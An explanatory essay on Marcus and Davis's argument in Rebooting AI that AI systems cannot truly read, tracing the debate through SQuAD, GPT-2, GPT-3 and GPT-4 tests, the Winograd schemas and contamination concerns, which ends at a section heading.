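# The reading-comprehension argument in Marcus and Davis's Rebooting AI

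## What Marcus and Davis argued

*Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* is a 2019 book by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who specialises in commonsense reasoning. Both made their careers at New York University. In the fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, they argued that the artificial intelligence of the day could not read, meaning it could not understand even a page of a children's story. They also argued that deep learning, already the dominant method in the field, would not solve the problem. Deep learning trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, so that they learn patterns instead of following hand-written rules.

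Marcus and Davis base their argument on how people read. Writers leave a great deal unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of people, objects, places and events. Readers combine this knowledge with the words to build what Marcus and Davis, borrowing from cognitive psychology, call a cognitive model, an internal record of the people, objects and events in a text and the relations among them. Later AI systems answer many questions that depend on this kind of knowledge well, although nobody hand-coded it into them, and Marcus and his critics still disagree about what that proves.

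### The reading machines of 2018

Marcus and Davis were arguing against two announcements from January 2018, in which Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba each reported a program that had outscored people on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Alibaba's program scored 82.44, Microsoft's 82.650 and people 82.304, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

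The test could not fully support the headline. To make SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read paragraphs from Wikipedia, write up to five questions about each, and highlight the answers. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, and every answer is a run of words in the paragraph. For example, given a passage about the weather and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", a program has to pick out the word "gravity". When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked a sample of 192 questions, only 13.6 percent required connecting several sentences.

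The human score was also a modest standard to beat. Other workers answered the same questions at a recommended pace of five in two minutes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the test's designers marked one worker's answer against the others'. The January scores counted only exact matches, so a worker who highlighted "under gravity" where the rest had highlighted "gravity" lost the point. On the measure that gives credit for partial overlap, programs did not pass the human level until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

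Marcus objected at once, writing in a post of 15 January 2018, reproduced by The Next Web, that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages". One of the builders, Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft's research division, conceded in a report carried by HeraldNet that the machine still failed on questions that took very simple reasoning. Marcus (2020) later reprinted an example of shallow matching in *The Next Decade in AI*. A SQuAD program had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

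The other announcement came from Google, which released Talk to Books in April 2018. The program took a question and returned sentences from more than 100,000 books. Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) explained the method in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*. Google's researchers had trained a network on a billion conversation-like pairs of sentences, from which it learned what a good response might look like. The network turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors. The program searched the books for sentences that fitted the user's.

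Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of the twenty answers named Judas, and nine had to do with Micah the Ephraimite, an obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they replaced "pieces of silver" with "coins", Judas appeared in only 10 percent of the answers. When they also replaced "betrayed" with "sold out", he appeared in none. They repeated the three queries in August 2019 for the book's website and counted three answers naming Judas for the first, one for the second and none for the third.

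So the program was following the wording of the question more closely than the event it described. The trial is weaker evidence about deep learning in general. The press article that Marcus and Davis mocked for its hype, which the World Economic Forum reprinted as *Google's new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018), reported that Kurzweil had said he did not intend the tool to replace keyword search. Kurzweil and Bernstein had also warned that the tool worked on single sentences and might take them out of context. A program that retrieves one sentence at a time cannot put two facts together, however its makers train it.

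### The lost wallet

The chapter's main example comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street. His father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds Thompson in a shop and asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, the old word for a wallet. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

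Marcus and Davis proposed five questions that a good reading system should be able to answer:

- Why did Thompson slap his pocket?
- Did he know that the wallet was missing before Almanzo spoke?
- What does Almanzo mean by "this" and "it"?
- Who came close to losing $1,500?
- Was the money all there?

People find these easy, even though they are implied questions, whose answers the reader has to infer. The text directly gives the answer to a stated question, such as how much money the wallet held.

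Thompson believes that his wallet is in his pocket until the boy's question makes him realize it might not be. He slaps the pocket because feeling it from outside is the quickest way to check. He feels no wallet there and concludes that he has lost it. Wilder wrote none of this down, so a reader has to work it out using several kinds of knowledge, which Marcus and Davis sorted roughly as follows.

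| What the reader knows | What kind of knowledge it is |
|---|---|
| A person can drop something and not notice | How events relate to states of mind |
| Wallets usually live in pockets | How people use objects |
| Wallets hold money, and people care about money because it buys things | People, customs and economics |
| Someone who starts to doubt an important belief will hurry to check it | What matters to people psychologically |
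| A hand on the outside of a pocket can detect what is inside | How objects interact, combined with how the senses work |

Readers must also adapt this knowledge to the circumstances. If Almanzo had announced that he had found his grandmother's wallet, nobody would expect Thompson to jump. A man can lose a wallet without knowing it, but not if a mugger has just taken it at knifepoint. Even "Is this it?" requires the reader to recognize that "this", the wallet in the boy's hand, and "it", the wallet Thompson has lost, are the same wallet.

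Marcus and Davis stressed that the passage was ordinary. They took a few lines from the *New York Times* of 25 April 2017, which noted that the singer Ella Fitzgerald would have turned 100 that day and that a saxophonist had played alongside her in 1990. They asked whether she was alive in 1960, whether she was alive in 1860, and whether the two ever met. To answer, a reader needs only subtraction and the knowledge that people are alive between birth and death and that musicians who play together have normally met. WolframAlpha, a question-answering service with large built-in databases, held the dates of her birth and death. But when asked whether she was alive in 1960, it answered "No", because it interpreted the question as whether she was alive now.

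On 16 November 2018, Marcus and Davis entered the story into the leading model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which let visitors try near-state-of-the-art reading systems. They asked how much money was in the pocketbook, what was in it, who owned it and who found it. The model got the amount and the owner right, but it wrongly gave "counted the money" as the contents and Thompson as the finder. When Marcus and Davis repeated the test on 10 August 2019, the answers to the same two questions were right and the other two were wrong.

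These four questions are easier than the five listed above, and the passage states or nearly states the answers to most of them. The result gives Marcus and Davis some support, since a program that cannot answer who found the wallet is unlikely to explain why its owner slapped his pocket. But their claim that no existing AI could reliably handle the five is still an inference, though a reasonable one, from a trial of one model on other questions. The institute's documentation for AllenNLP's *bidaf* also specifies that the answer to a question must be a span of the passage, so a program of that design could not have answered "yes" to the question about the money, whatever its network had learned.

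Language models, a different kind of system, arrived too late for the book, whose text Marcus and Davis finished in January 2019. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and nowadays usually trained further to follow instructions. In September 2019, Marcus and Davis adapted their chapter for *Wired* magazine under the same title and described giving the wallet story to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (Marcus and Davis, 2019). GPT-2 continued the story fluently, but in its version Thompson spent perhaps hours fetching the money from a safe place where he had hidden it, left it on a table, and then noticed more money hidden in the bed. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-2 had picked up a statistical link between wallets and safe places but had failed to keep track of the story.

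Marcus reported simpler failures a few months later. In one prompt, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". In another, two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, and GPT-2 put the number at seventeen. Its answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but it did not keep track of where the clothes or the frogs were.

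### The case against deep learning

Failures like these show what particular programs could not do. Marcus and Davis wanted to explain them, and their explanation has several parts.

Marcus and Davis start from compositionality, the way the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. In "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth", two phrases name heavenly bodies, another names a length, and the grammar combines them into a claim about distance. They argue that deep learning has no direct way to handle this and instead learns many correlations among features, without structure. As evidence, they cite a sentence they gave to Google Translate in August 2018, about an electrician "whom we called to fix the telephone" and who "works on Sundays". The French translation used *fonctionne*, the verb for a machine working, instead of *travaille*, the verb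 for a person working. By March 2019 the program translated the sentence correctly, but it went wrong again if they left off the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer".

The next difficulty is background knowledge. A network can match pictures to labels without any other knowledge, but almost every sentence of ordinary prose depends on facts from outside the text. Marcus and Davis saw no good way for deep learning to represent such facts or reason with them. A network may learn that "wallet" and "safe place" occur in similar sentences, but they wrote in the adaptation that it has no way to relate this to the fact that people like to protect their possessions.

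Marcus and Davis accepted that a network could learn to translate from more examples, and said that even sceptics like them were amazed by the results. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, which gives a network an enormous supply of matched sentences. They argued that question answering had no comparable source of data, and that even a database of that size would be a tiny sample of the questions people might ask. Deep learning, they said, has more trouble the further it gets from its training data.

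Marcus illustrated that last point with a small experiment. He trained a simple many-layered network to copy binary numbers, f(x) = x, but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network learned to copy even numbers, including some it had not seen. But when given the odd number 0011, which a person would copy correctly, it typically answered 0010. The correct final digit had always been 0 in training, so the network kept producing a 0 there; it had fitted the examples without learning the rule. How far this applies to language depends on what counts as straying from the training data. It also depends on Marcus and Davis's assumption that a system would learn to answer questions from a collection of questions and answers, as the SQuAD programs did. If a network could learn this from ordinary text, the shortage of such collections would matter much less.

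Marcus and Davis's most fundamental objection is that deep learning doesn't work the way reading does. They described deep learning as a fixed mapping from an input to a label, as from a photograph of a cat to the word "cat". A reader of the wallet story builds a mental model over time. She works out that there are three main characters, adds details about each, registers what happens, and revises the model as she goes, all before she answers questions about the story, translates it, or makes fun of it. Marcus later specified the minimum that such a model should contain: some entities, their properties, and information about time and events, including who knew what when. In his example, a person who hears that someone has put two books on an empty shelf, and then another, pictures a shelf with three books, though no sentence gave the total.

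To test the difference between a human reader and a deep-learning system, Marcus and Davis asked what would have happened if Thompson had felt for his wallet and found a bulge where he expected it. A person changes that one fact in a mental model of the scene and works out that Thompson would probably have told the boy he had lost nothing. Marcus and Davis wrote that for a deep-learning system, the question was "not even part of the paradigm".

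Marcus and Davis also gave a simpler example, involving the word "not". Someone had asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the nearest fast-food restaurant that was not a McDonald's, and Siri listed three branches of McDonald's. An ordinary program would make a list of restaurants and remove those that also appear on a list of McDonald's branches. These operations are elementary in programming, but Marcus and Davis argued that deep learning had developed around avoiding them, and that word statistics were a poor substitute, since nothing about Burger King is especially associated with "not".

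Resolving ambiguity also requires background knowledge, though the need is less obvious. In "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer", readers can tell that "she" is the aunt because callers do not answer their own calls and people seldom say what the listener already knows. The sentence comes from the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles that Davis helped to compile. Word-use frequencies can establish that "tried" probably does not refer to a court case, but Marcus and Davis argue that they cannot establish that "she" refers to the aunt.

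Much of this case depends on the word "direct". In 2019 nobody wrote lists, rules of grammar or facts about wallets into a deep-learning system in a form that a programmer could point to, but a network might still learn to do the same work indirectly. Marcus acknowledged this reply in a footnote on game-playing networks. He allowed that "hair-splitters" might find some self-generated internal model in them, but answered that such systems coped too poorly with new circumstances for the claim to be convincing. Because this answer relies on the systems' poor performance, it becomes weaker if they perform better.

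### What they did not claim

Marcus and Davis said explicitly that they thought machine reading was possible, and promised to sketch some of the necessary steps later in the book. They did not want to return to classical AI, the older tradition in which people write explicit symbols and rules for a machine to follow. They wrote that classical AI handles compositionality better and is a useful tool for building cognitive models, but that it is "mediocre at best at learning" and that language is too complex to encode by hand. A hand-written template that recognises "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" fails on "The moon lies roughly 240,000 miles away from the earth". Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had tried to give machines the knowledge needed to understand stories, but the field eventually gave up.

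Marcus made the same concession about CYC, a decades-long project to encode common sense for computers in formal logic. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* know and intend, but only because people had first translated the plot into logic.

Marcus and Davis wanted to combine neural networks for learning with explicit symbols, rules or programs, an approach researchers now usually call neurosymbolic. The book gave little detail on how to build such a system. Stephan Kolassa, who agreed with its criticisms, complained in his review *Two Cheers for Rebooting AI* (2020) that it offered no way forward for adding understanding. Marcus went further in his paper of the same year, proposing a programme of hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to derive a rich cognitive model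 from a text automatically.

### Four claims

Marcus and Davis's argument has four parts, which need different evidence. They claimed that the AI of 2019 could not read, that reading requires a cognitive model and the common sense to build one, and that deep learning alone cannot supply these. Finally, they proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge and symbolic operations.

The Judas queries, the two trials of the wallet story and GPT-2's frogs are all good evidence for the observation. They do not establish the limit, which is a claim about a whole method, including networks that nobody had yet built. To get from the observation to the limit, Marcus and Davis needed their explanation of the failures to be correct, and they made predictions from it. In discussing the electrician example, they wrote that Google might fix a particular sentence, but that the general problems would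 probably keep arising as long as the basic nature of the algorithm stayed the same. Marcus added that more data alone was "probably not going to solve this". He cited Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, which named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

That makes the limit testable. If a network with no hand-coded knowledge learned to read reliably, either it would have formed a cognitive model by itself, which would disprove the limit, or it would have read without one, which would disprove the claim that reading requires a cognitive model. The remedy could still be good practical advice, since a combined system might be cheaper or more dependable, but it would no longer be the only way to get a machine to read.

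## The critics' case from later language models, and the replies

Language models avoided one obstacle that Marcus and Davis had named, the shortage of questions and answers from which a network could learn. A language model can train on any text by predicting what comes next and adjusting its settings when the prediction is wrong. Some of that text consists of passages followed by questions and answers. As Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) explain in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, a network that gets better at predicting such text therefore tends to get better at answering questions.

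Marcus noted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that the book had gone to press before he and Davis had heard of GPT-2, so their claim about the limits of deep learning faced its main test after publication. Critics pointed to what each new model could do, while Marcus and Davis pointed to what it still got wrong, and much of the dispute was over how to count these successes and errors.

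### The lists of failures

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. He treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, as John Locke held, or needs some inborn framework. OpenAI had given the network no grammar and no notion of objects, space or time. It had trained the network's 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. Marcus admired GPT-2's fluency. When he gave it a passage about someone who had grown up in Athens, stopping after the word "fluent", it supplied "Greek".

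GPT-2 gave "Creole" as the language for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. When told that two trophies were on a table and another was added, it gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. Marcus asked three times for the likely language of a man from Delphi, which the prompt identified as a place in Greece, and got Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed.

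Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told the *New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension, since Shakespeare's audience probably did not expect him to compare his subject to a summer's day but still understood him. Marcus said that readers chiefly interpret, keeping track of objects and events over time. He was right about people, but Sutskever was describing what a machine would have to do to predict well. A network can learn from word patterns alone that some number follows "the total number is", but to supply the right number reliably, whatever the objects, it has to do something equivalent to adding. Marcus's prompts were prediction tasks that tested interpretation, so a model that began to pass them would count against his argument.

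GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay of the US Army Research Laboratory, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis published their verdict that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, and the full results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Of 157 tests, they graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

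In one test, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a defence lawyer due in court finds a stain on the trousers of the only available suit, but has a clean and stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 continued with the lawyer wearing the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed the lawyer in.

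Marcus and Davis attributed the first answer to correlations between words. They wrote that phrases like "You are now dead" often follow sentences about people who cannot smell what they are drinking, and that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They expected defenders to answer that a different wording would have worked, and gave an example in which a longer prompt asked GPT-3 to choose whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, and it chose correctly. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious objection to relying on GPT-3, but weaker support for the claim that it learns nothing more than correlations. However, one correct choice between two options is also slim evidence of knowledge.

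Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that the game handled reasonably, without keeping a record. Their list shows that GPT-3 made mistakes no attentive adult would make, but not how common such mistakes were.

Eight of the tests continued the wallet story, and Marcus and Davis graded six of them as successes. Six of the eight renamed the boy George and the owner Mr. Harris. Two tested the first of the book's five questions, why the man slapped his pocket. In both, Mr. Harris slaps a hand to his pocket "in order to", and GPT-3 correctly completed the sentence by saying he was checking that the wallet was still there. That explanation may have been in GPT-3's training data, since Marcus and Davis had published it in *Wired*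 a year earlier. In one of the two failures, GPT-3 made Almanzo a detective whom Thompson had come to consult. In the other, George promised to keep an eye out for a wallet that its owner had just taken back from him.

### Counting improvements

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used these lists to argue against Marcus in *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, Marcus shows that it fails at trivial tasks, a larger model then does those tasks, and the sceptics find slightly harder ones. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked, and correctly counted three trophies and four cookies.

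He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Four answers were right, including that the grape juice did no harm and that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Another got half a mark because it still had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court but added that this would not normally be appropriate. The last was still wrong, with the model adding "He will like a bottom" after a character advised against buying Jack a top because he already had one.

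Alexander also objected to some of the questions. In one, Marcus gave GPT-2 a passage in which someone left their keys in a pub and went home, then had it continue from "My keys are now". People usually write "now" when something has moved, so a model trained to continue text is more likely to put the keys somewhere else. When Alexander asked outright where the keys were, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, since someone could repair any particular fault in ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot of the 1960s, without making it intelligent. But he concluded that none of the published failures pointed to an ability that larger models would always lack.

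Marcus answered the next day. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change", because he thought both still lacked cognitive models of the world. He and Davis had been able to run only a few prompts, using other people's accounts, so each example was a well-informed guess about a weakness. He thought the test was whether the same kinds of failure would keep appearing, even if a later model got those particular examples right.

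Davis pointed out that Alexander had rerun only prompts that the earlier version got wrong, so his method could detect improvement but not deterioration. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 examples on the newer version, including ones that the old version had got right. They graded 40 (50 percent) as successes, compared with 45 percent two years earlier.

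The frog question, which GPT-2 had got wrong, shows how the selection works. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that there were seven frogs, but in 2022 it answered five. Alexander's sample could not have included this item because the earlier answer was right. GPT-3 also did worse in 2022 on a question about a photograph that supposedly showed the painter Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. In 2020 it had answered, at one setting, that the picture was a fake, but in 2022 it answered only that the picture was taken no earlier than 1928.

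Even an unchanged model would appear to improve if testers reran only the prompts it had failed, because language models usually pick among likely words partly at random. A model that gets each of a hundred prompts right half the time will fail about fifty on a first run and pass about twenty-five of those on a second.

The rise from 45 to 50 percent is also weak evidence. With 80 examples, chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference or conceal a larger one. Marcus and Davis had also built the set from prompts on which a version of GPT-3 did badly, so it was a poor measure of ordinary reading. The scores also depended on the grader. Davis and Marcus marked the lawyer's answer as a failure, although Alexander gave half a mark to a nearly identical one. They also reported that the newer version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, an improvement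 the percentages do not measure. Three of its four continuations of the wallet story succeeded, and it could now name the three guests left at a party after four others had gone, whereas the older version had forgotten one.

### Whether the improvement would stop

Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model had basically the same architecture with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many, though he and Marcus disagreed about where the trend led.

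Alexander argued that steady improvement gives no reason to expect later models to stop improving. He imagined a list of every reasoning problem one might give a person, with GPT-2 solving 20 percent and GPT-3 solving 40 percent, and asked what would prevent a later model from solving them all. Marcus agreed that each model solved more than the last, and he had not named a specific kind of problem that would stay out of reach. Alexander also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3.

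This is a good reply to anyone who infers the limit directly from the failures. It does not prove that improvement will continue, and Alexander himself put the odds that scale alone would be enough at close to 50-50. Marcus also had a reason to expect improvement to stop, which came from his explanation of the failures. He thought that more text teaches a network more about how people use words, but that no amount of it would produce a model of the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker found this explanation persuasive. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, and added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works as the models do. That may be true, but Marcus and Davis's limit concerned what machines can learn to do, and a machine might learn to read in a different way from people.

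Alexander attached probabilities to five forecasts, which make his side of the argument easier to check.

| Forecast of June 2022 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Met in substance in 2023, when Marcus called GPT-4 clearly better than its predecessors |
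| Before 2030, such a model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old at it | 66% | Three years left to run |
| The first system that most people accept as artificial general intelligence will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Depends on agreement that such a system exists |
| The same, and without a major shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic parts | 66% | As above |
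| The same, and with no major shift at all beyond extras such as sensors and a longer memory for text | 40% | As above |

The fourth forecast contradicts Marcus and Davis's remedy most directly. Marcus qualified the admission that settles the first forecast. In Communications of the ACM in 2023, he called GPT-4 "legitimately amazing" and said it did astonishingly well on standardized tests, but judged it better "only quantitatively", with much the same limits as before.

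### GPT-4 and contamination

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it the fifteen prompts from his essay and told it to complete each in fifty words or fewer. GPT-2 had failed nine of the prompts, and GPT-3 had failed the other six. GPT-4 got all fifteen right, including the ones about the lawyer and Jack's top.

The obvious objection was contamination, since Marcus's prompts were famous by then. Marcus himself had warned against testing a model on well-known examples word for word, because its training data almost certainly contained them. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on Marcus's prompts. The first reader reworded a couple of them in response, and GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had taken a similar precaution the year before, pairing each of Marcus's prompts with a comparable one of his own, and had found no sign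 that OpenAI had planted the answers.

Defenders of GPT-4 also argued that the essays by Marcus and Alexander reproduced the mistaken continuations, so a network that merely copied what it had read would have been more likely to produce a continuation in which the drinker of grape juice died than one in which he survived. This is evidence against accidental copying from those essays, but it does not rule out deliberate training on corrected answers, and a couple of reworded prompts is a small sample. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so in Marcus's view nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures. Without the data, however, he could not show that contamination was the explanation. Neither side could settle the question with prompts that had been on the web for years, and later researchers used stories that no model could have seen.

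The critics also complained that Marcus kept moving the goalposts. He replied that his criteria were all in the 2019 book and that the failures still fell under the headings he and Davis had used in 2020: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. These headings are so broad that one new mistake of any kind is enough to claim that a problem remains. If they mark a lasting gap, somebody should be able to write a fixed test under one of them that model after model fails. In Marcus's defence, nobody has an exact definition of the flexibility of the human mind, and as long as people keep finding important abilities that a model lacks, it is reasonable to say that the model falls short. That defence works better for general intelligence than for reading a story, because Marcus and Davis had specified in some detail what a system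 that reads stories should be able to do.

### McCarthy's robbery and the Winograd schemas

Two older tests of common sense in reading do not depend on prompts chosen to trip up a particular model. In 1976 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a *New York Times* story as one that machines should be able to understand. Robbers in a Brooklyn furniture store, dissatisfied with $1,200, pushed a 61-year-old salesman named John Hug down a lift shaft and tried to crush him with the lift. He flattened himself at the bottom and survived. McCarthy thought that a machine would need a parser to translate the story into an artificial language, a store of general facts about the world, and a problem solver to reason from both. Marcus and Davis later recommended a similar approach.

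Nobody had built any of these parts into GPT-3. Summers-Stay and colleagues gave McCarthy's 25 questions to a version that OpenAI had trained further on questions and answers. Four of its answers were clearly wrong, and perhaps five more were arguable. The smallest GPT-3 model answered only 12 or 13 correctly, but the three larger models without the extra training differed little from one another, so size did not fully explain the scores.

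The researchers added their own questions, many of them implied questions. GPT-3 could explain that Hug handed over the money because he feared that the robbers would kill him. It was also surprisingly good at many questions about what would have happened if the facts had been different, so Marcus and Davis's claim that such questions were entirely beyond deep learning no longer held for language models. But GPT-3 often went wrong when the answer took several steps. It answered that the lift would have crushed Hug if he had been on the second floor, and that the lift car reached the springs at the bottom of the shaft before he finished falling. When the researchers asked why there was an aeroplane in the store, it explained that the aeroplane was a display. A hint that it could say it had insufficient information fixed errors of that last sort, but also made it refuse to answer most of the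 questions about what might have happened.

Summers-Stay and colleagues considered contamination unlikely, though they could not rule it out. GPT-3 did about as well on their new questions as on McCarthy's, and none of its answers longer than two words matched his exactly. They also found no links on Reddit to McCarthy's paper, and OpenAI had said that it trained only on pages linked from Reddit. This third point is the weakest because OpenAI made that statement in 2019, before GPT-3. They concluded that the model met the challenge of the 1970s "at least superficially". To address its reasoning errors, they recommended combining language models with the deductive methods of early AI, which amounts to endorsing the remedy.

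Language models succeeded sooner on the Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that Davis helped to compile. In the best known, the reader must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, will be right only half the time. Hector Levesque, who devised the test in 2010, and his collaborators expected that a machine would need common sense to do well.

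In the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance, but this was not a fair test of Marcus and Davis's remedy because the programs' builders had supplied only the facts needed for the examples already published. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models raised the best score on the standard set to 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent in November. People usually score between 92 and 96 percent. So within about two months of the book's publication, networks were resolving most such pronouns correctly, although Marcus and Davis had thought the statistics of word use were a poor substitute for knowledge in this task.

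Marcus and Davis co-wrote that paper, in which they and their colleagues concede the defeat but deny that it shows common sense. Some of the puzzles could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people speak of repairing roofs far more often than trees. Annotators found this sort of clue in 37 of the 273 sentences. When other researchers tightened the scoring and tried to remove such clues and the effects of contamination, the models' results dropped significantly.

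A critic might call this moving the goalposts again, since the test's creators once expected that a system that could pass would also know a great deal more. But outsiders had raised the objection before any program came close to passing. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of puzzle without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their choices. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote their paper, models that picked the right noun often could not choose the right explanation from a list.

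## Tests on unseen stories and whole novels

To test reading without contamination, researchers need texts that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. They can also ask people the same questions to get a standard for judging the model.

### Eleven protected stories

The closest study to a new trial of the wallet story is *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, by Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) of McGill University. The researchers gave GPT-4 eleven stories from the Discourse Comprehension Test, which clinicians use to assess people with brain damage. The stories and questions are deliberately kept from the public, so they were probably not in GPT-4's training data. Each story is about 200 words long, is suitable for a reader aged ten or eleven, and describes a mildly funny event.

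In one story, some neighbours hold a garage sale. A man asks for a lumpy old mattress they were about to throw out. He explains that his "no-good father-in-law" is coming to visit and he doesn't want him to get too comfortable. Eight yes/no questions follow each story. Four are about stated information, such as whether the women put up a sign at a shopping center. The other four are about implied information, such as whether the man is married and whether he is fond of his father-in-law.

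GPT-4 got 82 of the 88 questions right and none wrong. On the other six, it replied that the story did not specify the answer. Shultz and colleagues gave each of these replies half a mark, which brought GPT-4's score to 96.6 percent. In an earlier study, 40 adults without brain damage had scored 93.1 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, and Shultz and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 understands such stories about as well as people do.

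All six hedged answers were to implied questions, however, so the comparison on those questions depends on how one marks them.

| Questions | 40 adults | GPT-4, half a mark for hedging | GPT-4, no mark for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 96.3% | 100% (44 of 44) | 100% (44 of 44) |
| Implied | 90.5% | 93.2% (41 of 44) | 86.4% (38 of 44) |
| All | 93.1% | 96.6% (85 of 88) | 93.2% (82 of 88) |

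Shultz and colleagues reported results on the implied questions only with half marks, but the stricter score can be calculated from their counts. On these questions, which matter most to Marcus and Davis, GPT-4 did slightly better or slightly worse than people, depending on the marking. Neither gap means much, since two more correct answers would have closed the gap under the stricter marking. Half marks are also defensible, because the adults had to answer yes or no and would be right about half the time if they guessed.

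A model can also answer correctly without making the intended inference. One question about the garage sale asks whether the day was cold. The women had made iced tea and sat in the shade, so the expected answer is no. GPT-4 answered "No" but added that the story gave no information about the temperature, so it had apparently missed these clues. This was the only story that an earlier article had printed in full, so GPT-4 might have seen it before.

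The comparison favoured GPT-4 in another respect, because the adults heard the stories and had to remember them, while GPT-4 had the text available when answering. Even so, 38 correct answers out of 44 is far more than the 22 that guessing would produce, and the unprompted reasons in GPT-4's answers were usually sensible. One was that the man must be married because he had mentioned a father-in-law. GPT-2, released only four years earlier, had lost track of a wallet within a few sentences.

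For harder reading, Shultz and colleagues cite OpenAI's own results, which put GPT-4 at the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college admission test, and at the 88th on the law school admission test. They also gave GPT-4 fourteen questions from the law school test, and it got them all right. In one, GPT-4 had to find the closest analogy to someone who buys a rare tulip bulb for a huge price and later sells bulbs of the same variety cheaply. It chose a publisher who pays a fortune for a novel and sells copies at a price almost anyone can afford. But these passages were online with explanations of the right answers, so they are weaker evidence than the protected stories.

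### Who kissed whom

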